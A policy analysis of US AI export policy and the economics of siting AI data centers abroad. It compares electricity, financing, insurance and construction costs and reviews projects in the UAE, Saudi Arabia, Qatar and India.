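In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang 2026), Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that the United States does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. Nvidia earns money on its chips wherever they end up. Huang also said that America should always get the best chips first, and more of them than any other country. Nvidia gives up little by conceding this, since most of the world's AI compute is already in the United States.

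The government makes a similar argument. William Kimmitt, the Commerce Department's under secretary for international trade, said that American leadership in AI "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies" (International Trade Administration, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). But many likely buyers, including Saudi Arabia and Indonesia, are not treaty allies.

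Supporters believe that countries which adopt American AI will find it hard to switch away from it. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, a customer that rents an American cloud keeps paying for it and builds its own software on top, so a Chinese competitor has to match the chips, the cloud platform and the applications. Selling chips alone creates a weaker tie, because the buyer can run Chinese software on them.

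Supporters of exports expect China to step in if Washington refuses to sell. The Center for a New American Security's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) points out that Alibaba and Huawei already market "AI in a box" to countries with less technical expertise. The package combines Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud and ready-made models. Two conservative institutes, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and the America First Policy Institute, also support exports as a way to stay ahead of China. But the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* asks for strict rules against diversion, the movement of chips to users who aren't allowed to have them.

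The Gulf offers capital and electricity as well as customers. In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Chavez (2025) lists Gulf capital for American-led AI development among the benefits of the 2025 deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. American companies also get electricity that they may struggle to find at home.

Buyers can see what Washington gains from their dependence, which weakens the argument. IFP supports exports but says that most countries want American technology without "American dependency", and that Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have good reasons to buy from both sides. It also advises officials to stop talking about dominance. According to CyberScoop, the order that created the export program refers to securing "our continued technological dominance", which is unlikely to reassure buyers.

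### The American AI Exports Program

The government's main tool for promoting these sales is the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025. The Commerce Department now calls it the American SI Exports Program, because the administration has adopted the name "Super Intelligence" for AI.

The program works through consortia, groups of companies that together offer a complete AI system: computing hardware, data tools, models, cybersecurity and applications. It excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). American commercial diplomats present the chosen packages to foreign governments and companies as a "menu". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that members also get diplomatic support, faster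 export license reviews and priority referrals for federal loans and other financing.

The program started slowly. Commerce was due to invite proposals by October 2025 but did not do so until April 2026. It received 78 applications by the end of June and in November chose 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) states that being chosen brings government support, "rather than an award of an export contract". So 16 months after Trump's order, the program had produced a list of approved sellers. Commerce also planned to open a second route on November 30 for companies already pursuing a specific foreign deal. These companies need to supply only the parts the customer wants.

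The government has negotiated the biggest Gulf deals directly with the countries. According to IFP, officials spent a year in intensive talks on the UAE's AI agreements before Trump's visit in May 2025. IFP doubts that they could do the same for dozens of countries at once. In November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an agreement with Qatar to allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

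Federal money is unlikely to change where large companies build. The two agencies most likely to finance the program, the International Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank, have about $305 billion to spend over six years. That is roughly $51 billion a year, or 8% of the $650 billion that IFP expects hyperscalers to invest in AI in 2026. The same money also has to pay for the agencies' other projects, such as roads, power plants and mines.

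A small loan or guarantee could matter more in a country that American companies would otherwise ignore. IFP therefore wants the program to concentrate on places where American and Chinese companies are competing for influence, such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, and to spend less effort on the Gulf, where American companies are already well established. It also wants the government to track whether data centers open and how much customers use them. It cites as a warning a 1 GW data center that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled.

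The program's results will be hard to judge even if sales follow. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the program should advance American foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 consortia, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If it makes a sale to a government in another country, the program may or may not have contributed.

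### The case for keeping frontier computing at home

People who want to keep AI computing at home are mainly concerned about the computing behind frontier models, and few of them object to every data center abroad. They worry that American developers will run short of chips, that foreign partners are too close to China, and that the United States will become tied to places it can't easily leave.

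Members of both parties in Congress have shared the worry about chips. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defense bill that included the GAIN AI Act, proposed by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. The act would have made chip companies offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Congress dropped it from the final law that December. Because the act mainly targeted China, it is only partial evidence that Congress wants to put American buyers ahead of Gulf ones.

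Whether chip exports leave American developers short of computing power depends on whether chips or electricity are scarcer, and on who owns the exported chips. If factories can't make enough chips, each chip sold to a Saudi company is one that an American company can't buy. But if American data centers don't yet have enough electricity, a chip may be put to use sooner in Abu Dhabi than in Virginia. Under the preliminary agreement that Chavez describes, the UAE could receive up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with 400,000 going to American companies operating there and 100,000 to G42. The American companies could still use their 400,000, so only G42's fifth would be foreign-owned.

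G42 is also the best-known example of the worry about China. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, asked Commerce to consider trade restrictions on the company over its Chinese connections. G42 has since removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies. Chavez says it did so voluntarily, partly in anticipation of a security agreement with Microsoft. Supporters of exports can reasonably say that the offer of American technology led G42 to cut these ties, but skeptics can reply that the UAE still does business with China and that G42 could buy Chinese equipment and shares again.

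Senators of both parties also distrust the industry's ability to police its own sales. At Huang's December hearing, they questioned him about chips smuggled into China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But a senator can want a crackdown on smuggling and still be happy for Microsoft to build in the UAE.

The worry about becoming tied to foreign sites comes mainly from policy institutes. Pilz, Mahmood and Heim (2025) warned in the RAND report *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* that power shortages could push American companies to build abroad, which could weaken the country's lead in computing and make theft of its technology more likely. In 2024, the Institute for Progress made a similar case for building at home in *Compute in America*, though it also supports the export program.

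If relations with a host country get worse, a company can stop sending chips there, but it can't move the data center back to the United States. Brookings adds that no agreement with a host government can guarantee a data center's physical safety. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East.

The Biden administration tried to enforce the home-first idea with numerical limits. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 offered large American cloud companies a general permission to ship chips abroad if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside a group of close allies. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

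A strict limit also has drawbacks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that too much control would shut American companies out of major markets and probably slow AI development. Home-first policies also work only if companies can build at home. RAND recognized this and saw America's power shortages as the problem to fix. If the government restricts building abroad while Ohio towns ban large data centers, the United States may end up with less computing power.

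Trump's proposed tax could also make exports harder to control. IFP prefers American-run cloud services to chip sales in countries that aren't close allies, because the operator can check who its customers are, see roughly how they use the chips and cut them off. A company that sells chips outright loses most of these abilities. If the tax applied to American companies that build abroad but not to chip sales to foreign companies, it would discourage the exports that Washington can supervise best.

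### Deciding by workload and country

A middle position is to let some computing go abroad and keep the rest at home. The Carnegie Endowment proposed sorting countries into tiers, with better treatment for partners such as India than the Biden rule gave them. In August 2026, Brookings proposed sorting the work as well. The kinds of work and equipment that companies could place in each country, and the terms, would depend on the kind of computing, the host's laws and relations with the United States, and who owns and operates the site.

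Brookings has not yet said which work should go where. Its August paper opened a nine-month project, with funding from Google's charitable arm, and later papers are due to provide a framework. But the August paper's questions already lead to quite different answers for three common cases.

**Inference for local users** is the easiest work to send abroad. A bank in Brazil may need its data to stay in the country, and if the data center fails, the cloud company can usually send the work elsewhere. IFP suggests protecting customers with confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data even while the chips are processing it.

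Local inference still carries a risk to the developer, because the data center needs a copy of the model's weights. A cautious developer could offer its older models in a country it trusts less and serve its best ones from home. Brookings puts inference that researchers use to develop new frontier models in the same sensitive group as training.

This category of work could be very large. Brookings cites a McKinsey projection that inference will use more energy than training from 2027, though the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI found the trend unclear in 2025.

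Training a frontier model is technically the easiest AI work to move abroad, because it can run far from users, but it is also the riskiest to move. One site holds the chips, the training data, the company's software and the unfinished model, and losing access halfway through could set the developer back by months. The usual argument for building in remote places with cheap power is therefore strongest for training, which is also the work the United States has most reason to keep at home.

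Under Brookings' questions, a training site in Canada would look much better than one in Saudi Arabia. The operator matters as well as the country. Of the Saudi projects announced in 2025, one was to have Amazon operate the cloud. In another, built around Nvidia chips, Humain was expected to own and operate everything. A rule that treated all Saudi data centers alike would not account for this difference. A developer could reduce the danger further by keeping a second large cluster at home, but then it would need less capacity abroad.

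Model weights take up very little space. The largest K2 Horizon model has 375 billion of them, which at the common size of two bytes each come to 750 gigabytes, small enough for a portable drive. Storing them takes almost no electricity, so a developer gains nothing by keeping its master copy in a country with cheap power. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice.

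Keeping the master copy of a model's weights in the United States only partly protects them, because training and inference both put copies wherever they run. For its partnership with G42, Microsoft considered a "vault-within-a-vault" that would separate the chips and weights from the rest of the data center. These precautions make no difference for models whose weights are published.

### What the camps disagree about

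Much of the disagreement comes down to facts about host countries and their suppliers.

| Question | What the export camp expects | What the home-first camp expects |
|---|---|---|
| Savings: how much money or time does a site abroad save? | Enough to justify the move | Too little to justify the risk |
| Capacity: do foreign sites add computing power? | They use chips that would otherwise wait for electricity | They take chips that American developers need |
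| Control: who decides how the chips are used? | Licenses and American operators keep Washington in charge | Control weakens once the chips are abroad |
| Chinese supply: could a host buy from China instead? | Huawei would take the business that America refused | China can't yet make enough good chips |
| Security: can a company protect a foreign site? | Yes, with good engineering and firm contracts | Not reliably against a missile or a foreign intelligence service |

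How strict the United States can be with foreign customers depends partly on what China can supply. If Huawei could equip a large campus in the Gulf next year, strict American conditions might lead the customer to buy from China. If it couldn't, the United States could demand inspections, American operators and limits on training, and still make the sale.

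## What cheap power and land save

Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data center, so even a large discount on it saves only a few percent. A 1 GW data center running at full power all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours (1,000 MW × 8,760 hours). If a host country sells that power for $30 per MWh (3 cents per kilowatt-hour) less than the American price, the operator saves about $263 million a year.

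The computers cost far more than the power. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of server capacity costs $44 billion to build, with $30 billion for computer hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reported estimates of $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein thought Nvidia's estimate was based on later chips.

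Comparing these sums with a yearly power bill means spreading them over the life of the equipment. To cover wear and the cost of capital, Epoch AI counts 24 cents a year for each dollar spent on servers and networks, and 13 cents for each dollar spent on buildings. Adding electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes, it estimates that a typical American site with 1 GW of computers costs $8.5 billion a year. The $263 million saving is 3.1% of that.

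Even 3.1% is slightly too high, because no data center runs at full power all year. Epoch AI assumes that the computers use 71% of their capacity on average and that cooling and other overhead add 14%, so the site draws about 810 MW. The $30 discount then saves $213 million a year, or 2.5%. At the American price in Epoch AI's model, 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the whole power bill is about $590 million a year, so even free electricity would save an operator about 7% of the yearly cost.

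Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers, expects a much bigger power bill of $1.3 billion a year for a gigawatt of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems. But it expects the hardware to lose six times that much value each year, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

### Power prices in the host countries

Saudi Arabia has some of the lowest published electricity prices. Saudi Electricity Company's *Bills and Consumption* lists 18 halalas (4.8 cents) per kilowatt-hour for cloud computing, and 12 halalas (3.2 cents) for some heavy users connected directly to the transmission grid. The average Saudi business paid 6.9 cents in June 2025, according to GlobalPetrolPrices' *Saudi Arabia electricity prices*.

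Prices in the UAE are higher and harder to establish. *Rates And Tariffs 2025*, from the Abu Dhabi electricity distributor ADDC, gives a commercial rate of 5.4 cents. Industrial customers above 1 MW appear to pay ADDC 7.4 cents, and about 10 cents at peak hours. GlobalPetrolPrices' *United Arab Emirates electricity prices* gives a national business price of 11 cents.

A site in a hot climate also needs more power. *AI and Energy* (Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Saudi energy think tank KAPSARC, puts the average PUE of existing Saudi data centers at 1.5. The figure in Epoch AI's American model is 1.14. The table applies both figures to 1 GW of computers running at 71% of capacity. A new AI campus in the Gulf would probably have a PUE between the two, because the Saudi average includes older buildings.

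| Price | Cents per kWh | Yearly bill at PUE 1.14 | Yearly bill at PUE 1.5 | Source of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, industrial average weighted by data center projects | 8.3 | $590 million | not applicable | Epoch AI |
| Saudi Arabia, heavy users on the transmission grid | 3.2 | $230 million | $300 million | Saudi Electricity Company |
| Saudi Arabia, cloud computing | 4.8 | $340 million | $450 million | Saudi Electricity Company |
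| Saudi Arabia, average business | 6.9 | $490 million | $640 million | GlobalPetrolPrices |
| Abu Dhabi, commercial | 5.4 | $390 million | $510 million | ADDC |
| Abu Dhabi, large industry off-peak | 7.4 | $520 million | $690 million | ADDC |
| UAE, average business | 11.0 | $780 million | $1,030 million | GlobalPetrolPrices |

At the Saudi cloud tariff, an operator would save between $140 million and $250 million a year, or 1.7% to 3% of the site's costs. At the average Saudi business price, power for a site with a PUE of 1.5 would cost more than power for an American site. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compared a 100 MW site in the UAE with one in the United States and found that energy was cheaper in the United States, construction was cheaper in the UAE, and total costs were similar. GovAI calls its estimates provisional, partly because nobody had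 yet built a data center of that size in the UAE.

However little India, Malaysia and Brazil charge for power, they can't save an operator more than the same 7%. Each cent off the price per kilowatt-hour saves about $71 million a year, or 0.8% of costs, so beating the American average by two cents would save less than 2%. Lower electricity tariffs helped Johor attract developers from Singapore, according to Cornell. Cornell also cites IEA findings that industrial power prices in several Southeast Asian countries moved by as much as 40% year to year between 2021 and 2023. A rise of that size could eliminate a two-cent advantage.

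### Who pays for a low tariff

A published tariff may differ from the cost of generating the electricity. The Saudi cabinet approved the cloud tariff in 2021 to help the country's digital economy grow, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reduces power tariff to boost cloud computing* (2021). If the electricity costs more than the tariff, the state, its utility or other customers pay the difference. For a 1 GW site with a PUE of 1.5, the difference would be about $93 million a year for every cent per kilowatt-hour that the tariff is below cost.

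A government can more easily afford to provide cheap power to one campus than to ten, and it can later raise the price. Saudi industrial electricity cost 11% more in April 2026 than a year earlier, according to Intratec's *Track Electricity Prices*. Abu Dhabi is preparing a data center tariff that would reflect the cost of supply, so that households and small companies don't subsidize the industry, according to MENA TECH's *Abu Dhabi plans dedicated power tariff for AI data centers*. The article doesn't give a price.

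It's also unclear whether AI data centers will get the Saudi cloud rate. To qualify, a facility must spend more than 20% of its operating costs on electricity, according to *Request Electrical Tariff*, an application page from CST, the Saudi technology regulator. An AI data center might qualify if CST leaves chip depreciation out of operating costs, but probably wouldn't if CST includes it. Alshehri and colleagues write that the government hasn't yet decided what data centers will pay.

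They also find that the electricity tariff matters less than keeping the computers busy. In their model, doubling the Saudi tariff raises the cost of each unit of computing by about 10%, while running the site at a tenth of its capacity instead of about three-quarters raises it several-fold. The model probably overstates the importance of electricity, because it uses a capital cost of only $10 billion per gigawatt.

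### Costs that cancel the saving

Water adds little to costs, even in the Gulf. A 1 GW site with evaporative cooling would spend $24 million to $40 million a year on water, at 1.8 to 3 liters per kilowatt-hour and Abu Dhabi's price of about $2.13 per thousand liters.

Where the grid is unreliable, data centers need backup supply, which Cornell estimates adds 10% to 20% to project costs. That figure comes from a 2019 article by the developer Digital Realty, before data centers were full of expensive AI chips, so it makes more sense to apply it only to the $14 billion that Epoch AI attributes to everything except computer hardware. The backup would then cost roughly $180 million to $360 million a year, about as much as the cheap power saves. A host with a dependable grid avoids most of this cost.

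An import duty of 4% on $30 billion of computers would cost about $290 million a year over the life of the equipment. A country that wants to host AI data centers therefore has to exempt their computers from duties, as the United States already does in part. Its 25% tariff on some advanced chips, introduced in January 2026, excludes chips for domestic data centers.

Borrowing can be expensive too. One extra percentage point of interest on $44 billion costs $440 million in the first year, then less as the borrower repays the loan. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume big American technology companies need a return of about 6% after inflation. Alshehri and colleagues use 10% for Saudi projects but say domestic financing could be cheaper. A hyperscaler that pays from its own profits may not face a higher rate abroad, but a local developer with weaker credit probably would.

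Gulf sites also need war insurance. For a short war, Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume an annual premium of 0.5% of capital cost, or $220 million on a $44 billion site. Their scenario also includes a six-month delay and 10% higher construction costs, and in it the UAE is 1.7% behind the United States in the lifetime value of a data center. In a longer war, with a one-year delay and a 1% premium, the UAE would be 7.8% behind.

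Some remote sites also need new cables. Cornell notes that inland Brazil has few long-distance fiber links and that many emerging markets depend on a small number of undersea routes, so a developer may have to pay for a second connection.

Cheap construction helps offset these costs. Cutting 10% from the $14 billion would save about $180 million a year, almost as much as the $30 discount on power. But Aykut and colleagues find that construction costs rise faster with capacity in upper-middle-income countries than in rich ones, so a low price for a small data center may not hold for a very large one.

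### Land and taxes

Free land saves very little. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use an average American price of $244,000 an acre and allow up to 250 acres for a 100 MW site. At that ratio, a 1 GW campus would need up to 2,500 acres, costing $610 million. Land doesn't wear out, so the yearly cost is only the return the money could have earned elsewhere, which at 6% is $37 million. That is less than half a percent of the cost of running the site.

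Tax breaks are worth more than cheap power and land, but American states already offer them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that losing typical state incentives would cut the lifetime value of a 100 MW data center by $338 million, or about 3.4%. Doubling its electricity price would cost $441 million. A host country's tax breaks therefore give it an advantage only if they exceed the American ones.

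India has proposed a tax holiday for foreign-owned AI data centers, but it had not taken effect by June 2026. In an optimistic case, the tax holiday could lift India above the United States in the ranking by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. American companies might not keep the full benefit, because they would still owe some US tax on their global profits.

### What an earlier start is worth

A 1 GW data center rented out at ordinary prices earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year, according to SemiAnalysis. At the higher figure, opening six months earlier brings in $6 billion, about as much as saving $263 million a year on electricity for 23 years.

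That comparison overstates the value of speed, because the site also has costs during those six months. Subtracting half of Epoch AI's $8.5 billion annual cost estimate leaves a profit of $1.75 billion, equal to about seven years of savings from cheaper power. But a data center may run for longer than that, and over twelve years the savings are worth about $2.2 billion in today's money, at a 6% discount rate. In an ordinary market, a lasting $30 discount on power is therefore worth slightly more than a six-month head start.

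A delay costs much more if the chips have already arrived, because the owner loses nearly the whole $6 billion in rent while the equipment ages in storage. Developers usually avoid this by taking delivery near the end of construction, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect that to become harder as companies commit to chip orders further in advance.

The market in 2026 has been very unusual. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) estimated in August that SpaceX could charge $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt a year for large amounts of computing power available within three to five months. A gigawatt rented at those prices for six months would earn about $11 billion to $21 billion after costs, at least as much as cheaper electricity would save in 40 years. AI developers can afford such prices because, by the same analysis, OpenAI and Anthropic can each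 earn more than $100 billion a year per gigawatt by selling access to their models.

Those prices may not last. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). A company choosing a site now will probably open it in about two years, when capacity that is available quickly may be less scarce.

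In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a six-month delay costs a 100 MW site $353 million in lifetime value. A $30 power discount, 40% of the American price they use, would be worth about $176 million by their figures, the same as opening three or four months sooner. The large gap between the delay and the discount depends on the high rents they assume. Initial revenue is nearly $200 million a month, or about $24 billion a year per gigawatt, twice the ordinary rate from SemiAnalysis.

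Speed was therefore the larger advantage in 2026, but it doesn't necessarily favor host countries. SpaceX's AI business built the first 300 MW of its Colossus site in the United States in 122 days, using gas turbines. Developers can justify paying twice as much for on-site power if it brings revenue forward, according to Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers*, which puts the extra cost at 2% to 6% of revenue. On $12 billion of revenue, that is $240 million to $720 million a year. An American developer can justify paying more for speed than it would save by using a host country's cheap power.

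Permits also take longer in some host countries. Cornell reports waits of 18 to 36 months in frontier markets, compared with 6 to 12 months in the most mature ones. Even in the ordinary market, an extra year of waiting would cost far more than a $30 discount could recover.

### If chips last longer or become cheaper

Cheap electricity matters more when the equipment costs less per year. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW site's yearly cost would fall from $8.5 billion to about $7 billion if the computers lasted seven years, which would make the $263 million saving 3.8% of the total. If they lasted only three years, the cost would rise to about $13 billion and the saving would be 2% of it. The owner would then lose money at ordinary rents of $12 billion, so opening early would only bring the losses forward.

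Longer-lived chips reduce the value of an early start only if rents also fall. With a yearly cost of $7 billion and a yearly rent of $12 billion, six extra months would still net $2.5 billion. But rents for older chips tend to fall as better ones appear, so a seven-year-old chip would earn much less than a new one.

Cheaper chips would probably reduce rents as well. If computer hardware cost half as much, the site's yearly cost would fall to about $4.9 billion, and the saving on power would rise to 5.4% of that cost. If rents also halved, to $6 billion a year, opening six months early would earn only about $550 million, roughly what cheaper electricity would save in two years, so price would clearly matter more than speed. But rents that low would mean that computing power was no longer scarce, and American companies would have less need to build new data centers abroad.

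## What has been built in the Gulf, India, Southeast Asia and Brazil

By early December 2026, host countries had announced far more AI capacity than they had built. Abu Dhabi was planning a 5 GW campus, but none of it was running. Saudi Arabia's main AI company was aiming for more than 6 GW by 2034, while the whole country had 467 MW of data centers at the start of 2026. An early start was worth more than cheap power in 2026, so a company choosing a site needed to know how quickly each host could get announced capacity running.

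The largest figure for a project is usually the one a government or company first announces. Lenders then finance part of it, and contractors build it in phases, often of 50 to 200 MW. The same megawatts can appear in separate announcements by the landowner, the contractor, the lender and the customer, so adding up press releases overstates the total.

### How fast the United States is building

Synergy Research Group, a market research company, counted more than 700 American data centers in the pipeline in July 2026, with 45 GW of new capacity, and expects total American capacity to double in three years (Haranas, 2026, *US Data Center Capacity Will 'Double' Despite 'Local' Concerns*). If the 45 GW accounts for that doubling, the United States will add about 15 GW a year, the capacity of three Abu Dhabi campuses.

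American data centers use an average of 29.2 GW of electricity, 43% of the world total, according to the International Data Center Authority's *Global Data Center Report* (2026). This figure is higher than some other estimates because it includes small server rooms. Much of the computing is also unrelated to AI. For AI alone, Alexander cites an estimate of about 15 GW at the start of 2026, rising to 50 GW by 2028.

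Customers are taking nearly all the data center capacity that developers can build. The main American markets had 10.9 GW in the first half of 2026, and only 1.4% of it was vacant, according to Vincent's *CBRE* (2026), which reports data from the property company CBRE. JLL, another property company, counted a record 25 GW of take-up in North America in the same six months, according to ServerNews' *В I полугодии 2026 года ЦОД в Северной Америке* (2026). That is almost as much power as all American data centers use, so most of it must be space that developers have yet to finish.

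American projects run late too. In *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, Patrizio (2026) warned in July that up to half of the capacity due that year could be delayed. Synergy's chief analyst told Haranas that local concerns "are crimping many new plans", but expected them to affect where companies build more than how much they build. Even at half the expected rate, the United States would add 7.5 GW a year.

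### The Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE's largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus, which President Trump helped unveil in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a 5 GW campus with a 1 GW first phase. G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42.

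The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion cluster that G42 is building. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would operate the cluster with Oracle. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced AI models. That would be inference for local users, but American companies would have most of the chips under the 2025 agreement, and nothing about the site limits those companies to Emirati customers. Alexander expects the rest of the campus to consist of separately owned data centers led by G42 and American partners.

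Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, reports that G42 has held preliminary talks with American companies about selling them a majority stake, partly to keep its access to advanced chips.

In December 2026, G42's data center company, Khazna, announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW and was starting to test their power and cooling before the computers are put into use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Khazna was also preparing to hand over a separate 100 MW data center in the emirate of Ajman, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026).

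G42 broke ground in May 2025, so the first buildings took about 19 months. OpenAI switched on its first 147 MW at Abilene in 13 months. If commissioning is quick, the Emirati buildings are still on course to match the estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues of about 22 months for a large data center in the UAE. That would be close to the American average of 24 months, and a good result for a country at war for much of the year. But these buildings make up only 4% of the planned campus.

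#### How the war changed the plan

The war with Iran affected the later phases much more than the first. Iran named Stargate UAE as a possible target in April, and officials began to rethink the whole design. They now expect to spread the remaining 4 GW across several sites and are considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources. G42 replied that work was going ahead as planned and that it continually reviews the details.

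Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or schedule. The project will probably cost more and take longer, because several sites need several grid connections and digging is slower than building on flat desert. Dispersing the campus also makes it less useful for training. A frontier developer that wants millions of chips in one place would get little from five separate one-gigawatt sites, whereas a company running models for users could easily spread its work across them.

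#### Electricity and gas

Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, writes that the full campus could use a quarter as much power as the UAE currently does. The four nuclear reactors at Barakah produce about a quarter of the country's electricity, so the campus would need the equivalent of a second Barakah, and the first took from 2012 to 2024 to build.

Solar and gas plants are quicker to build. In 2025 Masdar, Abu Dhabi's renewable energy company, announced a solar and battery plant that is supposed to supply 1 GW day and night from 2027. That is about as much as Stargate UAE needs. Gas could supply more, but the UAE already imports some of its gas by pipeline from Qatar. The country has enough power for the first gigawatt but would have to build a lot of new generation for the other four.

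Gulf builders also depend on foreign workers, from laborers to the engineers who install liquid cooling. A new round of fighting would make these workers harder to recruit.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia had 68 MW of data centers in 2021 and 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, according to official data cited by Hancock. That sevenfold growth averages about 90 MW a year, which the United States would add in about two days if it were building 15 GW a year. The Saudi figures cover all data centers, not only those used for AI. Alexander describes the roughly 1 GW that the Gulf states had installed or under construction at the end of 2024 as mainly conventional cloud computing.

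Humain is supposed to speed this up. In September 2026 it planned 1.9 GW of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. By November its target for 2030 had risen to 3 GW, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Meeting that target would mean adding about 750 MW a year, eight times the country's recent pace.

The company also aims to have 6% of the world's AI compute by 2034. Whether 6 GW would be enough depends on how much everyone else builds. Alexander quotes a forecast from the investment company Brookfield of 82 GW of AI computing worldwide in 2034, which would give Humain about 7%. The consultancy McKinsey forecasts 156 GW as early as 2030, and 6 GW would be less than 4% of that.

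#### What Humain is building

Humain's construction is at an early stage. Humain and the developer DataVolt have started building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, an industrial zone on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The Dutch-based cloud company Nebius signed a preliminary agreement in October for up to 50 MW there. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) gives a planned capacity of 360 MW, opening in phases from the last quarter of 2027. The 360 MW may be an early part of the 1.5 GW.

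In August, Humain expanded a construction contract with the Saudi company Al-Moammar from 50 MW to 250 MW, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026). In October, it was still seeking bids for another 100 MW site, in Riyadh, under a contract that MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) puts at about $1 billion. Humain's largest project, a 6 GW campus, is still at an early stage. It has a contractor working on infrastructure, but the design is not yet final, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026).

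American companies are the main customers so far. Together AI has agreed to take 250 MW, and Elon Musk announced a 500 MW data center for xAI in November 2025, according to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*. In October 2026, Humain announced up to 84 MW of new Nvidia systems. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 MW of this would go to an unnamed American customer.

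Humain plans up to 84 MW of AI capacity with NVIDIA, but only 14 MW was due to start in late 2026. An American customer's share was due in June 2027 and still depended on a final agreement, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). Humain has not said whether the 84 MW adds to its earlier targets or counts toward them.

#### Money is the tighter limit

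Humain says the war has not delayed it. Financing looks like a bigger problem, because Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, which owns 51% of Humain, wants its companies to rely on it less. The state oil company, Aramco, owns the other 49%.

In November, a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain $667 million, under a framework of up to $1.2 billion for 250 MW of capacity. The framework would cover roughly a tenth of the cost of that capacity, which is about $11 billion at Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt. Humain's owners have contributed about $2.6 billion for future investment, and the company hopes to raise a $2.5 billion fund. With the $667 million in loans, the total is about $5.8 billion, while 3 GW would cost $132 billion.

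The gap shrinks if customers bring their own chips. Humain would then pay only for buildings, power and cooling, about $42 billion at Epoch AI's prices, and it could borrow much of that against signed leases. It therefore needs customers before it can build. Humain plans to sell shares to the public by 2029, but a banker whom Hancock interviewed noted that most of the spending would still be ahead then.

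### Qatar

Qatar is much further behind. It had about a tenth of the Gulf's capacity at the end of 2024, or roughly 100 MW including sites under construction. In December 2025 its sovereign wealth fund launched an AI infrastructure company, Qai, which announced a $20 billion joint venture with Brookfield the same month, partly for projects in other countries. The chip agreement of November 2026 removes one obstacle, but Qatar now needs data centers to house the chips. It has plenty of gas to power them.

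### India

In October 2025, Google promised $15 billion over five years for an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, a port on India's east coast. The Indian companies AdaniConneX and Airtel are its partners. In November, a joint venture that includes Reliance Industries, India's largest private company, announced another $11 billion for a second 1 GW campus in the same city by 2030.

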